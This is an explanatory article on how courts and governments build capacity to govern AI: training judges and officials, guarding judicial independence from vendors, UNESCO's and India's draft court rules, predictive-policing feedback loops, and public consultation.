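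UNESCO's first online course and the competency framework both came out in 2022, before ChatGPT appeared that November. Sibal accepts that keeping training up to date is a continuing problem. When his DCAF interviewer remarked that a judge trained on one tool may face another in two years and have to start again, he said he totally agreed. A speaker at the Kyoto session had helped set up an executive master's programme and had to change the courses two years later because the subject had moved from data protection to AI.

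Instructions for using a particular chatbot may be useless within a year, but a judge will still need to ask what data a system used, who checked the result and whether the person affected can challenge it. The Oxford course seems sensible because it concentrates on such questions. Still, the examples need to be replaced regularly, and judges need time to come back for the new ones. A free course with recorded videos is cheap to repeat but can easily go out of date, while a three-day meeting can cover the latest cases but reaches only a few dozen people.

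### Training without money or authority

The more serious objection is that trained people can change little if their institutions don't let them. The welfare official may have learned to ask for a trial before buying the fraud software, but her training makes no difference to claimants if the minister has already announced the purchase and the ministry has no budget for testing. Sibal recognises this. He told DCAF that courts need enough people and resources to think through how they will govern a system before they use it.

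Wealthier governments have the same difficulty. The OECD's *Digital Government Outlook 2026* (2026) covers 36 member countries, though not the United States or Germany, and finds that 32 have training programmes to support AI in government. Only 13 offer training in using AI for public services, and 13 offer it for policymaking, so many officials probably learn what AI is without learning how to use it in their own jobs. Purchasing is a problem in these countries too, since only 21 of the 36 give officials central support for buying AI.

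At the Kyoto session, Nobu Nishigata, a Japanese government official, described a similar gap in his own government. He said its researchers understood the technology but its ordinary administrators needed to know more, and that he hoped UNESCO would help.

Who receives the training also matters when money is short. Sam George, a Ghanaian member of parliament, told the session that most courses for parliaments go to the members, who in many African countries serve no more than two terms. The clerks and researchers who help them write laws may stay for 25 or 30 years. He thought judges were a good investment for the same reason. If he is right, the 29 countries asking for help with their parliaments should send permanent staff to the training as well as politicians.

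Staff also need a reason to finish their training. A participant who had worked on Peru's digital skills strategy said that women in the civil service were the least likely to enrol in and complete its courses, partly because they had more work at home. She contrasted this with the United Arab Emirates, where officials earn badges for applying what they have learned, and the badges count in their annual evaluations.

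The Colombian course covered the privacy risks of using AI, but court staff also needed a secure tool and a clear rule about what they could use. About four in five of the court staff who used AI had free versions, whose providers may reuse what people type into them or share it with others. A clerk who pastes in a case file could therefore expose a litigant's private details. The course ended in May 2024, and it was December before the judicial council adopted guidelines telling staff to avoid free commercial chatbots.

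## Who should decide how AI is used in courts and government?

Training helps judges and officials ask better questions about an AI system, but somebody still has to decide whether to adopt it, on what terms, and when to stop using it. In his DCAF interview, Sibal objected to courts leaving AI to the IT team, and he wants the judiciary to decide even when a company offers the tool for free.

### Vendors and judicial independence

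Sibal extends judicial independence to include protection from companies that supply AI tools, as well as the usual protection from governments and litigants who want a particular ruling. Before a court acquires a tool, he wants it to ask who holds the data, who decides how the algorithm works, and whether the court or the vendor is in control. He said that companies in many countries now offer courts free tools for pilots, and that courts tend to accept them without asking these questions.

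The vendor of a legal research tool can influence a court because the tool determines which past rulings a judge sees first. A change to the ranking could lead judges to rely on different precedents, perhaps without noticing. Judges' searches may also reveal what they think about a pending case, and the vendor or one of its customers could be a party to that case. Both problems are harder to prevent when the court adopts the tool through a free pilot, because it may skip the purchasing process in which it would normally set conditions.

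Courts have used commercial legal databases for decades, and those rank search results too. Sibal names no case in which a vendor's tool changed a ruling. The risk probably grows when judges read an AI tool's answer instead of the rulings behind it, which is easier to do with a chatbot than with a list of search results.

The evidence that courts are poorly protected is stronger than the evidence that vendors have abused their position. UNDP warns that courts become more dependent on private providers when they have no standard way to evaluate vendors or monitor their tools. UNDP's *Ahead of India AI Impact Summit, experts discuss safeguards for AI* reports similar problems in Indian courts, including limited transparency in how they select vendors. According to Legal Tech Monitor's *AI in the Courtroom* (2026), the critical risks in UNESCO's final court guidelines include private control,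 subtle manipulation through biased outputs, and pressure on courts to adopt AI without safeguards.

Sibal said the body that oversees AI could sit either in the courts or in the ministry of justice. But a ministry belongs to the executive, which is often a party in court. If the ministry chose the judges' research tool, it could threaten their independence as much as a company could. His own argument therefore favours a body that the courts run.

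### One court and a free research tool

Suppose a company offers an appeal court a free six-month trial of an AI research tool. The court has a long backlog and its president wants to accept. Sibal would have the court start with a strategy instead of the trial. The court would check whether its past rulings exist in digital form, whether it has enough computing power, and who will train and support the judges. It would also set limits on use, such as letting the tool find rulings but not summarise them. If half the rulings are on paper, the court may decide to scan them first and turn down the offer for now.

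Next, the court appoints a committee to carry out the strategy. Sibal wants this committee to define what happens at each stage of a tool's life and to answer questions when something goes wrong. At present, he said, a court that has a problem with a pilot project may not know whom to ask. The committee needs judges as well as technical staff, because an engineer can measure how often the tool misses a relevant ruling but can't say how many misses are acceptable in a criminal appeal.

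The committee then writes guidelines for its own court. UNESCO's guidelines, which Sibal referred to in the interview, are a possible starting point. He was the online moderator of a session about them, according to IGF's *Guidelines for the use of AI systems by judiciary* (2024), but UNESCO's list of contributors to the draft doesn't include him. Juan David Gutiérrez, who also co-wrote the study of Colombian court staff, prepared the first version of UNESCO's guidelines.

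UNESCO's August 2024 draft had 13 principles, while the final version has 15, according to Digital Watch. Under the draft, courts should prohibit or restrict any generative AI tool whose provider can train its models on what users type. If the free tool's terms allowed such training, the appeal court would have to negotiate different terms or refuse the offer.

Before the pilot begins, the committee carries out an ethical impact assessment, a structured review of whom the system could harm or exclude. In Sibal and Neupane's account of such checks, developers and users examine the choice of data and the values behind the design beforehand, and afterwards monitor the results for violations of rights such as privacy and equality. The appeal court might find that the tool searches rulings in the capital's main language well but misses many from regions where courts write in another. This would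 put appellants from those regions at a disadvantage, although nobody designed the tool to exclude them.

UNESCO's draft says courts should carry out these assessments with the groups concerned and make them available for public consultation. It also notes that the EU's AI Act classes systems that help judges research and interpret the law as high-risk. European law therefore requires risk management and human oversight even for a research tool that may look like a minor office purchase.

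Sibal also wants the court to document why it adopted the tool, so that an auditor can later check whether the tool still serves that purpose. If the appeal court wanted faster research, the audit should measure research time as well as missed rulings. Under the draft, courts should get the vendor's agreement to audits when they acquire a system. The appeal court should get this agreement before the pilot starts, because it will have less bargaining power once its judges depend on the tool.

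Finally, the court tells the public which tools it uses, what it uses them for and how they were developed. In its draft, UNESCO suggests an online register, updated at least once a year, and says judges should give the parties a chance to contest decisions that AI supported. Suppose a tenant loses her appeal and learns that the judge relied on an AI tool. Her lawyer finds that the tool missed a recent ruling that supports her case. Because the court disclosed its use of the tool, she knows what to challenge, but she still needs a further right of appeal and a lawyer she can afford.

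This order is sensible, but the courts Sibal is most concerned about would find it hard to follow. A court that cannot afford a data analyst will struggle to audit a vendor. UNESCO's draft partly addresses this by advising judges whose courts do no assessments to choose tools that the provider or outside experts have tested. But the provider has an interest in the result, so tests by outside experts are preferable. Courts could also save effort by applying the full sequence to tools that affect rulings and a shorter one to tools that schedule hearings.

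The final guidelines resemble Sibal's approach in several ways. They cover AI systems from procurement to evaluation, according to CADE, and leave countries to write rules that suit their own legal systems. They also recommend that judicial authorities periodically assess how their members use AI, according to *UNESCO Sets Guidelines for AI Use in Courts*, a summary by the law firm Marval. These checks matter because judges may use chatbots their court never approved.

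### India's draft rules

India is a useful comparison because its Supreme Court has put many of these steps into draft regulations, which appear with the court's *Extension of time for submission of views/comments* (2026). Nothing in the regulations indicates that Sibal helped write them.

Under the draft, the Supreme Court and every High Court would set up an AI committee with at least three judges. The committee would approve a system only after a technical and ethical impact assessment covering the system's training data, risk of bias and ability to explain its output. Each court would keep a register of its AI systems and audit them at least once a year. Courts would also have to tell the parties when AI materially assists in work that may affect their proceedings.

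The rules on vendors go further than anything Sibal described to DCAF. A private company would need written approval before providing any AI service to a court, even a free pilot. Its contract would have to let court staff inspect the system and its data, limit what the company does with court data, and specify who is liable for harm. If a company built a tool with court data, the court would own the tool or have a permanent free licence to use it.

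However, Sibal wants a court to explain why it has adopted a tool, whereas India's draft has a presumption in favour of responsible adoption and requires an authority that refuses a tool to give its reasons in writing. The committee can still reject an unsafe system, but a judge who is merely unsure whether the court needs it would find it harder to refuse.

The two also differ on audits. UNESCO's draft lets courts hire outside specialists, while India's requires in-house audits and forbids courts to share source code or datasets with outsiders for an audit elsewhere. India's approach protects confidential data, but every High Court then needs people who can examine an AI system, and the institution that approved a tool has to judge whether the approval was a mistake.

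The draft lets a litigant apply to the court if a prohibited use of AI, such as scoring her likelihood of reoffending, harmed her. Using a research tool is permitted, even if the tool misses a ruling, so the tenant in the example would have to rely on an ordinary appeal or on any complaints procedure her High Court chose to create.

### How predictive policing can confirm its own mistakes

Sibal told DCAF that institutions under pressure tend to look for an easy technical solution, citing predictive policing as an example. The numbers below are invented to show the problem he described. Two districts have the same amount of crime, but police send three times as many patrols to one of them, and each patrol records two crimes a month.

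| Invented example | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes that actually occur each month | 100 | 100 |
| Patrols in the first month | 30 | 10 |
| Crimes the patrols record | 60 | 20 |
| Share of crime the software forecasts | 75% | 25% |
| Patrols in the second month, if police follow the forecast | 30 | 10 |

The second month produces the same records as the first, so the software makes the same forecast. The police cannot tell from the data that the districts are equal. If commanders respond to the forecast by moving five more patrols from B to A, the patrols record 70 crimes in A and 10 in B, and A's share of recorded crime rises to almost 88% although crime itself has not changed.

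An auditor would miss this if she only compared the forecast with the next month's records. The software would appear perfectly accurate, because it predicted that 75% of recorded crime would be in A and 75% was. She needs evidence that doesn't depend on where the police went.

Suppose residents of each district also report 20 crimes a month that no patrol saw. The records then contain 80 crimes in A and 40 in B, so A's share falls to 67%. If police follow that forecast, the share falls to about 61% the next month and keeps moving towards half. Real reports would be less reliable, since people who distrust the police may not call them, but these reports could still weaken the cycle.

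Sibal recommends ethical impact assessments here too. They would help only if they covered how the police had collected the records, as well as whether the software processed them correctly. India's stricter draft bans courts from using AI to predict anyone's behaviour, including for bail decisions. The draft applies to courts, so it would not stop a police force from using such predictions to plan its patrols.

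### Why Sibal wants public consultation

Sibal gave DCAF two reasons for consulting the public as well as experts. The first is that consultation can reveal whom a tool might exclude. Residents of District A, for example, may know that police stop them more often than people elsewhere, even if nobody in the ministry does. The second is that people may trust the tool more if they or their representatives had a say, though a government could also win that trust by listening politely and then changing nothing.

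He also described projects in fragile and conflict-affected countries that use AI to analyse community discussions in several languages and inform policy. These projects could include people who would never answer a written consultation. But the software determines which of their concerns reach officials, so somebody who speaks the language should compare its summaries with what people said.

In 2021, Sibal and Neupane made a broader case for the multi-stakeholder approach, arguing that it brings in more expertise, makes decisions more transparent, gives participants a sense of ownership and can stop one interest group from capturing policy. Drawing on UNESCO's experience with internet governance, they wrote that the approach comes under strain when one party decides alone or when governments and companies form partnerships without civil society. It also loses legitimacy when companies stay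 away or take part without being open about it.

Riezebos, Saxena and colleagues (2022) wrote a more practical guide, *Multistakeholder AI Development*, for UNESCO and the Innovation for Policy Foundation, with Sibal as one of seven contributing authors. It sets out ten steps for developing a national AI policy, not for choosing a tool for one court. A government first informs the public about AI, agrees on definitions, appoints an expert group and publishes a timetable. While drafting the policy, it holds open consultations, responds to feedback, leaves room for later changes and builds on human rights and data protection. It then adopts an action plan and monitors the results.

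Chile shows how this can work on a large scale. According to Riezebos and colleagues, more than 1,300 people and organisations held their own roundtables and sent in comments over six months, and another 400 people attended 69 regional meetings. When the government published a draft strategy, participants' average agreement with its objectives was over 80%. The turnout was impressive, but experts had already chosen the topics that guided the first round. The 80% figure also covers only people who chose to take part, so it doesn't measure agreement among Chileans in general.

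Senegal gave participants more influence over a law to support start-ups. Entrepreneurs organised a workshop to propose solutions, and its facilitators wrote the first draft. A committee of entrepreneurs, officials and the World Bank then met weekly for about a year before parliament adopted the law. The people with the most influence also stood to gain from the law, and tax relief was one of their themes. A similar process for a fraud-detection system would need to give benefit claimants as much influence as the firms selling the software.

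### Does being consulted mean having a say?

Critics of multi-stakeholder processes say that consultation can legitimise a decision officials have already made. For example, a ministry could sign a contract for fraud-detection software, then invite comments and tell the public it consulted widely. Unequal funding makes this worse, because a software company can pay someone to attend every meeting, while a claimants' group may depend on a volunteer who has to take a day off work.

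Riezebos and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They cite research showing that such processes can reinforce inequalities when participants have unequal knowledge, money and access to information. They also acknowledge that a process may have little effect if it is short or its connection to the formal decision is unclear. In their guide, they warn governments against choosing only the proposals that fit existing plans and turning consultation into "a mere box-ticking exercise".

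The guide relies mainly on transparency. Governments should publish the comments they receive and explain in the final policy why they accepted or rejected them. The guide also calls for funding and training for groups that usually lack both, and for information about how people can appeal if they feel unheard. These measures make it harder for a ministry to ignore criticism, but they don't give anyone outside government the power to stop a decision. Funding may also be a problem, because a ministry that cannot afford to test its software may be reluctant to pay for its critics to attend meetings.

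This matters more for some institutions than others. An outside group that could veto a court's choice of research tool would have the kind of influence over judges that Sibal doesn't want vendors to have. Courts therefore have a good reason to consult people but keep the final decision. A welfare ministry has less reason to keep it, and parliament could require the ministry to get an independent body's approval before automating decisions about benefits.

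Timing is a more practical test. If the ministry consults claimants before signing the contract and says in advance what findings would lead it to cancel the purchase, their evidence can still change the outcome. After it signs, they can usually influence only the details. The guide acknowledges that the impact of participation is difficult to measure, so a cancelled or rewritten project may be better evidence of impact than the number of people who attended the consultations.

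India's draft regulations also show how limited a consultation can be. The Supreme Court of India published them on 3 June 2026 and gave the public until 20 June to comment by email, then extended the deadline to 15 July after people asked for more time. Seventeen days was very short for a draft of about 30 pages covering every court in the country, though the extension suggests the court was listening. Once the rules are in force, AI committees may invite suggestions from universities, researchers and companies, but that provision doesn't mention groups that represent litigants.

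### Cooperation between countries

Countries could share some of this work. Sibal and Neupane recommend that African governments, the African Union and the continent's regional economic communities lead regional working groups on AI governance. Each group would take on one priority, and governments could jointly pay for solutions to common problems. Smart Africa had already set a precedent with a working group that brought together experts from governments, companies, universities and international organisations to guide an AI blueprint for the continent.

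Working together could help countries most when they negotiate with vendors. A small country's courts have little influence over a large software company, but the company would find it harder to refuse ten countries that insist on the same audit clause. But a common template might reflect the priorities of whichever government or donor had the staff to write it.

National help desks would deal with more immediate questions. A court that had just received a free offer could ask whether the contract was safe to sign, and get an answer before the pilot began. The desk couldn't supply staff, so the court would still need people to act on the advice. Sibal and Neupane also suggest connecting the desks to national internet governance forums, where companies and civil society groups already meet.

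Three-way partnerships would provide more sustained help. A court that wanted to set up an AI register could learn from a neighbouring country that already had one, while a donor paid for the exchange. The neighbour's staff would probably understand the court's budget and legal system better than a consultant from Europe would. Much existing support involves only two countries. China, for example, supports annual training in digital technologies, including AI, for government staff in Gambia.

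The UN's 2026 capacity-building network offers a global alternative to these regional arrangements. It can draw on more experts, but neighbouring countries are more likely to share languages, legal traditions and suppliers. The two could complement each other if the network helped courts find partners and followed the needs the courts stated, as Sibal and Neupane wanted donors to do.

Few courts can afford their own auditors, so sharing them would be a good place to start. Several countries could fund a small team to test the same research tool in each of their languages and publish the results. They would have to agree on how to protect case files, and some would need to change their rules first. Under India's draft, for instance, a court could not send its data to such a team for testing elsewhere.
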